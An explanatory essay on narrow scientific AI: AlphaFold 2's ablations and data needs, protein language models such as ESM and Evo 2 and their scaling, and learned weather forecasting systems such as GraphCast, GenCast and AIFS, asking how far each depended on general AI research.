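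CASP14 covered only 87 domains, the compact units into which assessors divide proteins. Jumper and colleagues therefore also tested the program on structures added to the PDB after they had collected their training data. On 3,144 complete chains with no close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. Complete chains are harder to predict than single domains because the domains must also be positioned correctly relative to each other, so this result suggests that the contest targets were not unusually favourable. The program's confidence score predicted its actual accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 across 10,795 chains. Once the alignment is ready, predicting the structure of a 384-residue protein takes about a minute on one graphics chip, and a 2,500-residue protein takes about two hours.

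### Which ingredients it needed

AlphaFold 2 combines methods from general AI research, design specific to proteins, and public data. Whether it could have been built without general AI depends partly on which of these it needed. Researchers investigate this with ablations, in which they remove a part and measure how much accuracy falls. They learn the most when they retrain the network without the part, so that the rest can adapt. Disabling a part of a finished network takes less compute, but it only shows how much that network depends on the part.

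Attention and training to predict hidden residues came from language research, and self-distillation came from machine learning more broadly. AlphaFold 2 reached high accuracy even without self-distillation, though Jumper and colleagues say adding it helped considerably. AlQuraishi reads their ablations as showing that training to predict hidden residues was critical for proteins with few known relatives, but not for those with none, since a single sequence contains no evolutionary pattern to learn. None of the ablations removed attention entirely.

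Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, disabled parts of the trained network one at a time and scored its predictions for 154 proteins on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling the transition layers, small networks that process each entry separately and appear in every transformer, did the most damage. It lowered the score by a median of 0.77 in the pair grid and 0.83 in the alignment grid. Turning off triangle attention made little difference for most proteins. When they turned off all the attention in the Evoformer except one of the two kinds that operate on the alignment, the median loss was only 0.09. They conclude that the network relies heavily on evolutionary relationships. That may be true, but they describe the two kinds the opposite way round from Jumper and colleagues, so it's unclear whether the remaining kind compared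 species or positions. And since nobody retrained the network without the transition layers, these results don't show that another design would need them.

The protein-specific parts seem surprisingly replaceable one at a time. Either form of triangle update can largely replace the other. AlQuraishi was shocked by how little accuracy fell without invariant point attention, which outsiders had expected to be central to the program. A much cruder step that predicts positions directly from the network's description of each residue did nearly as well. Accuracy dropped considerably only when the developers also removed recycling, so the two seem to be alternative ways of refining a rough structure. AlQuraishi thought that removing recycling alone made almost no difference, whereas Jumper and colleagues say that it "contributes markedly to accuracy".

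The remaining parts still contained a great deal of built-in knowledge, and there is good reason to expect that AlphaFold 2 needed it. By one estimate, the program had about 0.38 pieces of training data per parameter. A language model that makes the best use of its computing budget gets about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, roughly fifty times as many. With as little data as AlphaFold 2 had, a network that had to learn geometry from scratch might memorise its examples. The comparison is rough, since a residue with known coordinates contains different information from a word, and AlphaFold 2 also learned from alignments and its own predictions. It still helps explain why the designers put so much effort into the structure of the network. AlphaFold 3, which had far more predicted structures to learn from, could drop some of the parts that contained built-in knowledge.

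AlphaFold's accuracy depends on having enough related protein sequences to compare. When Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins without the Big Fantastic Database, the mean score fell by 0.4 GDT points. Without another large database, MGnify, it fell by 0.7, and without both, it fell by 6.1. Each database mostly makes up for the loss of the other, so removing only one understates how much AlphaFold relies on them. Even with both missing, most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. The difference seems to come from how many related sequences remain. Accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but not to refine it.

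AlphaFold 2 was trained on far more known structures than it needed. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) retrained an open-source copy of the program on random samples of the PDB. They measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that compares distances between nearby residues. The copy reached 0.83 with all the data, and passed 0.81 after a short training run with 10,000 protein chains, under 8% of the total. With 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly above AlphaFold 1's median of 0.62 at CASP13, although AlphaFold 1 had been trained on more than 100,000. Those last two scores come from different sets of proteins, so the gap of 0.02 may not mean much. But the difference in training data is so large that AlphaFold 2's design must explain much of the improvement.

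The variety of training structures mattered more than their number. Ahdritz and colleagues removed whole families of shapes from the training data and tested each network on a common set of recent proteins. Networks trained on half of the shape families scored 0.79, those trained on a tenth scored 0.68, and those trained on a twentieth scored 0.57. Yet a network that had seen almost no β-sheets, one of the two most common local patterns in proteins, still scored about 0.7 on proteins with both patterns. These experiments reduced the number of structures but not the databases behind the alignments, so they don't show that 1,000 structures would be enough in a field without billions of related sequences. Ahdritz and colleagues were thinking of applying the result to another field when they pointed out that the PDB holds only 1,664 RNA structures.

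On this evidence, only a large public collection of protein sequences was clearly indispensable to AlphaFold 2. A modest but varied set of experimental structures came next in importance, and neither came from AI research. In *Starting at Go*, James Rothman (2023) likewise stresses the decades of laboratory work and earlier statistical methods that DeepMind built on. But every team in the contest had access to these resources, and the other teams' median error was about three times as large as AlphaFold 2's. AlphaFold 2 stood out because of its network and training, where protein-specific design and general methods are hardest to separate. AlQuraishi guessed that academic groups would have needed at least another five or six years to match it.

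The result also counts against Gwern's prediction in the earlier debate that systems choosing their own data would overtake those learning from fixed data sets. AlphaFold 2 learned from an archive that other people had compiled, supplemented by its own predictions, and never chose an experiment.

### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

After CASP14, the contest's co-founder John Moult said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. He qualified this in August 2026, in comments to the journalist Mary Randolph for *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. Moult still called the accuracy an amazing achievement. But many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and scientists still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins. He described "a whole string of these problems" that "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

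Some of these gaps follow from the way AlphaFold 2 learned. Its training rewards it for producing the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, so for a protein that opens and closes, it tends to predict one form when a biologist may need both. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences*, a 2026 review, lists movement, flexibility and the chemical changes that cells make to finished proteins among the features that a single static structure does not fully capture. Disordered regions are an extreme case because they have no fixed shape, so no single set of coordinates is correct for them. The review still counts these regions among the areas where AlphaFold's predictions have been especially useful.

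AlphaFold 2 is also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins, such as those that bridge two parts of a larger complex. It takes one chain at a time as input, so it lacks the information it needs. Oddly, it often does well when the missing partner is smaller. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that gives blood its colour, and AlphaFold 2 can leave the right space for the haem even though its input doesn't include it. Presumably it was trained on enough similar proteins to learn what structures such sequences have in the PDB.

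Even a perfect predictor of final shapes would not explain folding. Zakharova points out that more than 200 million predicted structures have not led anyone to a general principle of how proteins fold. She considers three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
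3. Scientific knowledge can't consist of principles that no human has any way of accessing.

Zakharova rejects the last of these claims. She argues that because scientists rely on AlphaFold's predictions much as they rely on other established results, the principles hidden in the network count as scientific knowledge even though nobody can state them.

Her argument holds only if the network contains principles of folding rather than just an elaborate record of past examples. Some evidence suggests it does. AlQuraishi suspects that for proteins with many relatives, AlphaFold 2 mostly infers the shape from the alignment, as older programs did, and that for proteins with few, it applies general knowledge of protein physics. The long search for the shape of ORF8 fits this idea, as does the large drop in accuracy on proteins with few relatives when both refinement methods are missing. But this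 is speculation on his part, and the intermediate structures are steps in a calculation, not a record of how the protein folds in a cell. It also seems too early to say that humans cannot access what the network has learned. Jumper and colleagues could watch a structure form block by block, and Hayes and Krishnan could identify which parts of the network a given protein depends on.

Biologists have used AlphaFold's structures without waiting for an explanation. According to Zakharova, most of them take a structure from the public database and build on it, and test it in the laboratory much later, if at all. This is close to what Yudkowsky expected, which was that people would have to test or trust a powerful tool's answers because they could not check its reasoning. Biologists have better grounds for trust than he feared, since AlphaFold 2 passed a blind test and gives a confidence score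 for every residue.

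## Protein language models, 2019–2026

AlphaFold 2 searches databases for a protein's relatives and compares them every time it makes a prediction. A protein language model does most of this comparison during training, when it processes millions or billions of sequences one at a time. Its parameters store what it learns about which amino acids occur together, so it can then work from a single sequence. The training method comes almost unchanged from the language model BERT, so these systems test how much a narrow system can borrow from language research while remaining narrow.

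### Filling in the blanks

The training program hides some of the letters in a sequence, and the network gives a probability for each of the 20 amino acids at every gap. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, an introduction to one such model, shows the exercise on the start of a fluorescent protein, MSK_EEL_TG_VPI, where the missing letters are G, F and V. For a sequence *x* with hidden positions *M*, the error that training reduces is

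$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}),$$

averaged over many sequences and many choices of gaps. The term after the bar stands for all the letters that are still visible. The lower the probability that the network gives to the right letter, the larger the error.

The seven-letter fragment from the discussion of alignments shows what this teaches. Its four versions are GKLASEV, GKLATEV, GELASKV and GELATKV. Suppose a network trains only on these and has to complete GKLAS_V. The hidden letter is E in two versions and K in the other two, so a network that ignores the context can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for an error of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A network that has learned to use the K at position 2 gives E a probability close to one, so its error is close to zero. In GKLA_EV, S and T are equally likely whatever the other letters are, so training cannot reduce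 the error below 1 bit.

The bit that the network saves by using position 2 is exactly the mutual information between positions 2 and 6. In general,

$$H(x_i) - H(x_i \mid x_j) = I(i,j),$$

where *H* is the average error of the best possible guess, first without and then with knowledge of position *j*. Training therefore favours weights that connect positions that vary together, and many such positions touch in the folded protein. Nobody has to show the network a structure.

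Real training is harder because the sequences come from thousands of protein families, and the network has to infer the family from the visible letters before it can use these relationships. Shared ancestry also remains a problem. Recognising a sequence's close relatives makes its missing letters much easier to predict, so learning family history improves the network's predictions whether or not that history has anything to do with how the protein works.

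### From ESM-1b to ESMFold

The first protein language models date from 2019. According to the review *Foundation models in molecular biology*, SeqVec used an older type of network that processes a sequence in order, and a project called TAPE then compared several designs and found that transformers did best. In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021), most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, made the transformer about 17 times larger. They never gave their model, ESM-1b, a protein structure, but they could use a simple linear formula to extract information about a protein's shape from the model's internal numbers.

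In 2023 the same group published ESM-2, with up to 15 billion parameters. In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues found that more structural detail appeared as the network grew. The gains varied by protein, with the predicted structure of one test protein becoming accurate at 150 million parameters and that of another only at 15 billion.

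To get atomic coordinates, Lin and colleagues attached a second network to the language model and called the combination ESMFold. The second network is a simplified Evoformer followed by a structure module much like AlphaFold 2's. ESMFold was up to 60 times faster than AlphaFold 2 because it skips the search for related sequences. It was less accurate overall, but about as accurate on sequences that the language model could fill in well. This speed let the group predict 617 million structures in two weeks on about 2,000 graphics chips. About 225 million of those structures had high confidence scores.

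ESMFold relied partly on AlphaFold for its training data. Its training set included experimental structures and, as *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* notes, about 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. AlphaFold made those predictions from alignments, so ESMFold indirectly learned some of its structural information from alignments, through distillation.

### What the network has learned

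Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested whether ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding and concluded that it had not. A program that predicts a protein's shape from one sequence might seem to have learned this physics, since a real protein folds without information about related proteins.

The first test used 18 shortened proteins. Cells sometimes leave out part of a gene's instructions, and the resulting protein may lack a piece that the rest needs to fold. One shortened version of human myoglobin is missing two helices. Without them, a patch of oily residues that is normally covered would be exposed to water, so the remaining piece probably unfolds or takes another shape. ESMFold predicted that it would keep the shape it has in the complete protein, to within 0.81 Å. AlphaFold 2 made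 the same prediction, to within 0.49 Å, and both programs reported high confidence in such predictions. No one has measured the real shapes of these fragments, but a program that had learned how proteins fold should at least have been less confident. The result also counts against the suggestion that AlphaFold 2 has learned general principles of protein physics, or at least suggests that it does not apply them when it can rely on its familiarity with a protein family.

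Zhang and colleagues then looked for what ESM-2 does instead. They changed each residue of a protein to every other amino acid in turn and recorded how the predictions shifted at all the other positions. This gave them a table of dependencies between positions, which they compared with the tables that older statistical methods calculate from alignments. The tables looked very similar. Across 1,431 proteins, 80% of ESM-2's strongest long-range dependencies were real contacts, compared with 67% for an older method.

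In another experiment they hid all of a protein except two short segments that touch, then uncovered more letters until the network predicted the contact. Uncovering the segments' immediate neighbours worked about three times as well as uncovering the same number of letters at random. The predicted contact often appeared all at once. For two helices in a starch-binding protein, the network predicted nothing with 13 neighbours visible on each side and the complete contact with 14. It seems to predict contacts by recognising pairs of local patterns that it has learned usually occur together, without needing to identify the whole protein.

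This account comes with a rough estimate of how big the network has to be. UniProt, the main protein database, has about 20,000 known families. If the average protein has 256 residues, and each pair of positions needs a 20 × 20 table of amino acid combinations, then storing every pair would take

$$20{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{2}(256^2) \times 20^2 \approx 260 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. Storing only pairs that touch, at about four contacts per residue, takes about 4 billion. ESM-2's improvement tapered off at about 3 billion. The agreement may be luck, because a network does not store tables this way and can share patterns between families. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a bigger network would need more families to learn from, and adding parameters alone would do little.

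### ESM3, ESMFold2 and the billion-structure atlas

The ESM developers left Meta, founded the company EvolutionaryScale, and later moved to Biohub, a non-profit funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Their next model, ESM3, extended the fill-in exercise beyond amino acids. Thomas Hayes, Roshan Rao and colleagues also converted a protein's local shapes and known functions into tokens, so that the network could complete any of the three from whatever parts of the others a user supplied. They used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein, made it in the laboratory and found that it glowed. Their 2025 paper in *Science*, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, takes its title from an estimate of how long evolution would have taken to produce a protein so different from the known ones; the model itself did not simulate evolution.

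ESM Cambrian, or ESMC, went back to plain amino acid sequences and used far more of them, about 2.8 billion according to Biohub (2026). Many come from microbes known only from DNA in soil or seawater. The largest version has 6 billion parameters and, according to Biohub's *ESMC 600M*, took 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is enough to matter for laws that set thresholds by compute.

ESMFold2, which Biohub released in May 2026, uses ESMC as a fixed first stage and adds a diffusion model that generates atomic positions. Unlike ESMFold, it also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. Biohub reports that it matches or beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together, including antibodies and their targets. One would expect a language model to have an advantage with antibodies, because they change so quickly that an alignment of related sequences provides little information. Biohub's technical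 description of the model, *ESMFold2*, still recommends adding an alignment for difficult proteins.

The developers also ran the predictor in reverse to design proteins that stick to a chosen target. As Yoo, in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on the Biohub preprint, explains it, the search looks for a sequence *x* and a structure *s* of the bound pair that make

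$$p(s \mid x, t)\,p(x)$$

as large as possible, where *t* is the target. The sequence has to be plausible as a protein and also has to produce a convincing fit. The program starts with a rough sequence and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction improves the score. Biohub made designs for five proteins involved in cancer and immunity. Between 36% and 88% of the small designs bound their target, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of those based on antibodies. These are the developers' own tests, but a protein either binds in the laboratory or it doesn't, which makes them better evidence than another score against old structures.

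Biohub then used ESMFold2 to build an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold database. The scientists interviewed for *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) were impressed but had reservations. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, wanted to know how ESMFold2 performs on proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that the first ESMFold wasn't especially good at unusual structures, particularly those from environmental samples. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT, one of Zhang's co-authors, regarded the atlas as a supplement to AlphaFold's database. He pointed out that Biohub had not compared ESMFold2 directly with some strong open-source rivals.

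Steinegger's doubt matters for the atlas as a whole, because most of its entries are poorly studied environmental proteins. ESMC trained on many more of their sequences than ESM-2 did, which may well help. But ESMFold2 learned to turn sequences into structures using the Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold's predictions, and the AlphaFold database excludes environmental sequences. Nobody yet knows how many of the billion structures are correct where they would be most informative.

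### Evo 2 and DNA

DNA is also a string of letters, written in an alphabet of four, and it contains the instructions both for making a protein and for controlling when a cell makes it. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learns from DNA by predicting the next letter, as most text models learn by predicting the next word. Its training data, OpenGenome2, is a public collection of sequences from all domains of life. IFP, an American think tank, reports that the model can detect interactions between stretches of DNA that are very far apart, predict which mutations may cause disease, and write new DNA.

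NVIDIA gave Evo 2's developers the use of 2,000 of its H100 chips. IFP estimates that the final training run would otherwise have cost about $10 million, which few university laboratories could pay. Public science provided the data and biological expertise, but the computing came from a company whose main business is selling chips for general AI.

### Do larger models keep getting better?

Developers of text models spend heavily on size because they have found scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's error and its parameters, data and compute. Whether protein models follow similar laws is disputed. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) says that they do, and that existing models are still undertrained. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) concludes the opposite. In its experiments, training reached a plateau whatever the size of the model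 or data set. A model that stopped at the plateau after a single pass through the data did about as well on unfamiliar proteins as larger models trained with much more compute.

*Liferature*, a glia.ca essay on these models, says the 7-billion- and 40-billion-parameter versions of Evo 2 show that the scaling laws for text models also hold for biological sequences, but two model sizes are too few to establish a scaling law.

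ESMC is the best evidence for scaling so far. Biohub measures how well contacts can be predicted from a model's internal numbers. For a protein of length *L*, it takes the *L* contacts predicted most confidently and calculates the share that are real. This share rose steadily each time training compute was multiplied, up to 6 billion parameters, as small trial runs had predicted. The 6-billion version also clearly beat the 15-billion ESM-2. Yoo attributes ESM-2's plateau to its data, about 50 million sequences compared with ESMC's 2.8 billion. That fits the storage estimate above, in which a network learns all the families in its data before it reaches its storage capacity. The network's design also changed between the two generations, so data may not fully explain the improvement.

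On another test, size has bought much less. ProteinGym is a collection of laboratory experiments that measure how mutations affect a protein's performance. A language model can predict these effects without further training by comparing the probabilities of two sequences:

$$\text{score} = \log p(x_{\text{mutant}}) - \log p(x_{\text{original}}).$$

In the toy example, changing GKLASEV to GKLASKV would put two positive charges next to each other. No training sequence has that combination, so the model gives the mutation a very low score, in effect predicting that it is harmful. Researchers then check how closely the model's ranking of mutations matches the ranking from experiments.

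Making the models larger eventually stops improving their results on this test. In May 2025 Pascal Notin, the lead author of ProteinGym, asked in a blog post whether protein language models had hit a "scaling wall". More data has not reliably helped either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on snapshots of a public sequence database from 2011 to 2024, and found no clear sign of a scaling law in their ProteinGym results. It infers that the field has not yet reached data saturation. The results seem equally compatible with a less hopeful interpretation, that more sequences of the same kind would not help much with this task.

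Performance on contacts and performance on mutations probably diverge because of what the models are trained to do. As a model gets better at predicting which sequences exist, it also captures more of everything that shaped them, including ancestry and which organisms scientists happened to sample. Contacts leave a strong trace in such a model, but the effect of one mutation on one protein's stability is subtler. A very large model may give a harmful mutation a high probability because a close relative carries it, or give a harmless one a low probability because it never happened to arise in evolution. If so, correcting these errors requires measurements of function, which are much more expensive to collect than sequences.

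### Where human language comes in

*ESM*, from the technology podcast Latent Space, presents ESMFold2 as a case of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with enough compute tend to beat methods with built-in expert knowledge. It claims that a plain transformer with enough varied data can outdo AlphaFold 3. However, a footnote points out that training on AlphaFold's predictions makes the system partly a distillation of AlphaFold and indirectly dependent on alignments. The complete structure predictor therefore still depends on a specialised one, although its language model is generic.

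Using a general method does not make a model general-purpose. ESMC was trained on one task and can help predict structures, estimate the effects of mutations, sort proteins by function and design new ones. That is a wide range of uses, but they all concern proteins, so the model is still narrow.

Text does enter the ESM system at one point. Biohub used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks ESMC's internal numbers into about 16,000 features, each active on only a few kinds of sequence. According to Yoo, GPT-5 agents then examined the proteins that activate each feature, proposed a description in words, and tested it on other proteins. Some features correspond to concepts that biologists already use, such as segments that cross a cell membrane, and hundreds respond to disordered regions. These descriptions weaken Zakharova's premise that nobody can state what such a network has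 learned. The general-purpose model, GPT-5, only labels the features, which makes the atlas easier to search but doesn't change any of its predicted structures.

Other developers have trained a single model on both text and protein data. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences built GPT-4b micro by further training a small relative of GPT-4o on protein sequences, biological text and structures. They used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. Their success shows that one model can usefully combine text and protein data, but not whether the text made it better at working with proteins. Testing that would require a comparison model with the same size, compute and protein data but no text. ESMC is not matched to GPT-4b micro in this way, though its results show that a model can learn a great deal about proteins without text.

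This line of work therefore supports the claim that scientific systems can operate without general AI. The claim that they can originate without it is weaker here than for AlphaFold 2, where specialised geometry accounted for much of the design. ESM took its architecture and training exercise from language research, along with the confidence that more compute would improve results. Sal Candido, one of its developers, says in Benchling's *Behind the Model* that the series "tracked the evolution of language models like GPT or Claude". A defender of separate development can answer that the transformer and BERT are already public, so a slowdown in general AI now would not take them away. That is true of the methods, but it is less clear who would have paid for the later models, or supplied the chips, without a large general AI industry.

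Fill-in training needs no labelled answers, which removes one obstacle to using it in other sciences. Evo 2 shows that the approach extends at least from proteins to DNA. Both fields have billions of sequences that evolution has already filtered, because organisms whose proteins fail tend not to leave descendants. A random list of chemical formulas or soil measurements has not been filtered this way, and a network trained to fill in its gaps might learn little beyond what people had chosen to record.

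## Weather forecasting, 2018–2026

Physics limits which weather can follow which, much as evolution has filtered protein sequences, and meteorologists have spent decades turning scattered measurements into a complete record of the atmosphere. Neural networks trained on that record now forecast most weather variables better than the physics models that helped produce it. These networks use no language model and draw fairly little on general AI, but nearly all of them still depend on a physics model to supply their training data and estimate the current weather.

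### Physics models and the ERA5 archive

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into many millions of cells and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. A computer uses the equations of atmospheric motion to calculate how every cell will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. Weather services have worked this way since the 1950s, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026). The usual standard of comparison is the physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution ten-day forecast takes about an hour to run on a cluster with 11,664 processor cores.

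Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so since 1992 ECMWF has also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that begin from slightly different conditions. If 10 of 50 runs bring rain to Paris on Friday, the chance of rain is about 20%.

Finding the starting state is a hard problem in itself, because instruments cover only part of the atmosphere at any moment. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining new observations with a recent forecast, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. For a single temperature, with forecast *x_f* and observation *y*, the best estimate is

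$$x_a = x_f + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_o^2}\,(y - x_f),$$

where *σ_f* and *σ_o* are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Suppose the forecast is 12 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 °C shows 15 °C. The observation gets a weight of 0.8, and the estimate is 14.4 °C. ECMWF does the equivalent for the whole globe at once, using all the observations from a window of several hours. Meteorologists call the resulting picture of the atmosphere an analysis.

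A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to decades of old observations. ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, uses the physics model that was in operation in 2016. It gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940 on a grid of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 km at the equator. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026), a set of slides on the centre's newer systems, puts the one-off computing requirement of ERA5 at 15 billion units and that of a high-resolution physics forecast at 180,000. On those figures, producing ERA5 took as much computing as about 83,000 forecasts.

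ERA5 is a blend of measurement and simulation. Where observations are sparse, its values come mostly from the physics model and share that model's weaknesses. Its rainfall data, for example, have known biases, so some developers leave rainfall out of their main comparisons.

### From coarse experiments to competitive forecasts

The first networks trained on such archives were far too coarse to replace a physics model. Around 2018, ECMWF staff trained one at a resolution of roughly 500 km to predict a single quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level. In 2020, the best learned model that could step the weather forward in time handled four variables on a grid with a spacing of about 200 km. In 2021, Martin Schultz and colleagues were still asking in the title of an article whether deep learning could beat numerical weather prediction.

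Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, made a large part of the jump alone. His network predicted six variables at 13 heights on a one-degree grid, in six-hour steps. Each step contained about five million numbers, 50 to 2,000 times as much information as earlier models carried. The network had 6.7 million parameters and took five and a half days to train on one graphics chip, at a cost of about $370. Once trained, it produced a five-day forecast in less than a second.

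On data from 2020, the network generally beat the United States' global physics model and fell a little short of ECMWF's. Keisler acknowledged limitations. He compared the forecasts at a coarse scale, which hides the fine detail that physics models add. He also started his forecasts from ERA5, which can include observations made up to 12 hours after the nominal starting time, and he shifted his results by six hours to compensate. Beyond about six days, hexagonal patterns appeared in the forecasts, apparently because of the grid inside the network.

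Keisler attributes the improvement partly to the denser grid and partly to how he measured error. He divided each variable by the amount it typically changes in three hours, so the network learned to predict changes in the weather, and reproducing stable patterns such as the warmth of the tropics did little to lower its error.

Large companies were working on the same problem. NVIDIA's FourCastNet, also from February 2022, used a grid of 0.25 degrees and ran about 10,000 times faster than ECMWF's model. In November Huawei introduced Pangu-Weather, a transformer, and claimed that it predicted tropical cyclone tracks more accurately than ECMWF's model. DeepMind followed in December with GraphCast.

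### GraphCast, step by step

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022; published in *Science* in 2023) describes a larger network related to Keisler's. Its input is the current state of the global atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. Each state contains about 236 million numbers, covering five variables at the surface and six at each of 37 heights for 1,038,240 grid points.

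Points on a latitude-longitude grid are closer together near the poles, so GraphCast first moves the data to a more even mesh. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, produces 40,962 points. A small network, the encoder, summarises the weather around each point.

The mesh points then exchange messages in 16 rounds. In each round, every link from a sender *s* to a receiver *r* carries a message, and the receiver updates its own numbers from the sum of the messages it gets:

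$$m_{sr} = f(e_{sr}, v_s, v_r), \qquad v_r \leftarrow v_r + g\Big(v_r, \sum_s m_{sr}\Big).$$

Here *v* stands for the numbers stored at a point, *e* describes the length and direction of the link, and *f* and *g* are small networks with weights learned in training. The links on the finest mesh are only about 110 km long, so information could travel less than 2,000 km in 16 rounds using those links alone. The model therefore also includes the links from all the coarser meshes. The longest of these span about 7,000 km, so a message can cross an ocean in a single round.

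Finally, a decoder maps the result back to the original grid. For each grid point, it uses the three corners of the mesh triangle containing that point to predict the change over the next six hours, which the program adds to the current state. The new state and the one before it become the next input. Forty of these six-hour steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They first measured the error after one step, then gradually extended this to 12 steps, or three days, so that the network learned to work from its own slightly wrong output. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, few by the standards of current AI, and training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips.

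GraphCast's developers compared it with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). GraphCast had a smaller error on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which counted least in training. When the top two levels were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. It also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately from 18 hours to nearly five days ahead, although its developers had not trained it specifically for cyclones.

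In the main comparison, Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5, and ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own later analyses. This was reasonable, because it tested each system against the kind of data it started from. But the result measures agreement with an analysis, and people may care more about what the nearest weather station records.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise the squared difference between forecast and outcome, which can favour a forecast of weather that will not happen. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 mm in both towns, for a total squared error of 800, so its average is 400. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a total squared error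 of 200, so it scores better, although there is no chance that both towns will get 10 mm.

In general, for an uncertain outcome *Y* and a forecast *f*,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-f\big)^2.$$

No forecast can reduce the first term, and the second is smallest when *f* is the average of all possible outcomes. As the future becomes less certain, that average gets smoother and storms fade out of it. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard set of tests for learned weather models, likewise notes that the average of ECMWF's physics ensemble often scores very well but is not a realistic forecast.

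Averaging can also distort quantities that users calculate from the forecast. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average wind is zero, even though the wind speed will be 10 metres per second in either case. GraphCast's forecasts underestimate wind speeds for this reason.

Lam and colleagues tested whether GraphCast's advantage came from blurring its forecasts. They smoothed both sets of forecasts by whatever amount most reduced their errors, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the targets. Blurring therefore explains only a little of its advantage.

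Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, avoided the averaging by using a diffusion model. For each 12-hour step, GenCast draws one possible state of the atmosphere, guided by the two previous states. A 15-day forecast is a chain of 30 such draws:

$$p(X^{1:30}\mid X^0,X^{-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{29} p(X^{t+1}\mid X^t,X^{t-1}).$$

Repeating the process with fresh noise produces an ensemble. In the two-town example, about half the runs would put the storm over one town and the rest over the other, and none would show drizzle over both.

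GenCast beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets in data from 2019. Price and colleagues also made an ensemble from GraphCast by varying its starting state, but it beat ECMWF's on only 27%. A network that is excellent at single forecasts can evidently be poor at predicting the range of possible outcomes. If preparing for a cyclone costs a hundredth of the loss from being unprepared, GenCast's three-day forecasts had 38% more economic value than the physics ensemble's, by a standard measure.

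ECMWF took another route for its own learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, learns from a score that rewards the right amount of spread, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the forecast and *y* is what happened, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

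and lower is better. Take the rain in one of the two towns. A forecast of exactly 10 mm is always wrong by 10 and has no spread, so its score is 10. A forecast that puts half its probability on 0 mm and half on 20 mm is also wrong by 10 on average, but its draws differ by 10 on average, so its score is 5. A confident forecast of 20 mm averages 10. Under this score, the forecast that admits both possibilities beats the blurred one and the overconfident one.

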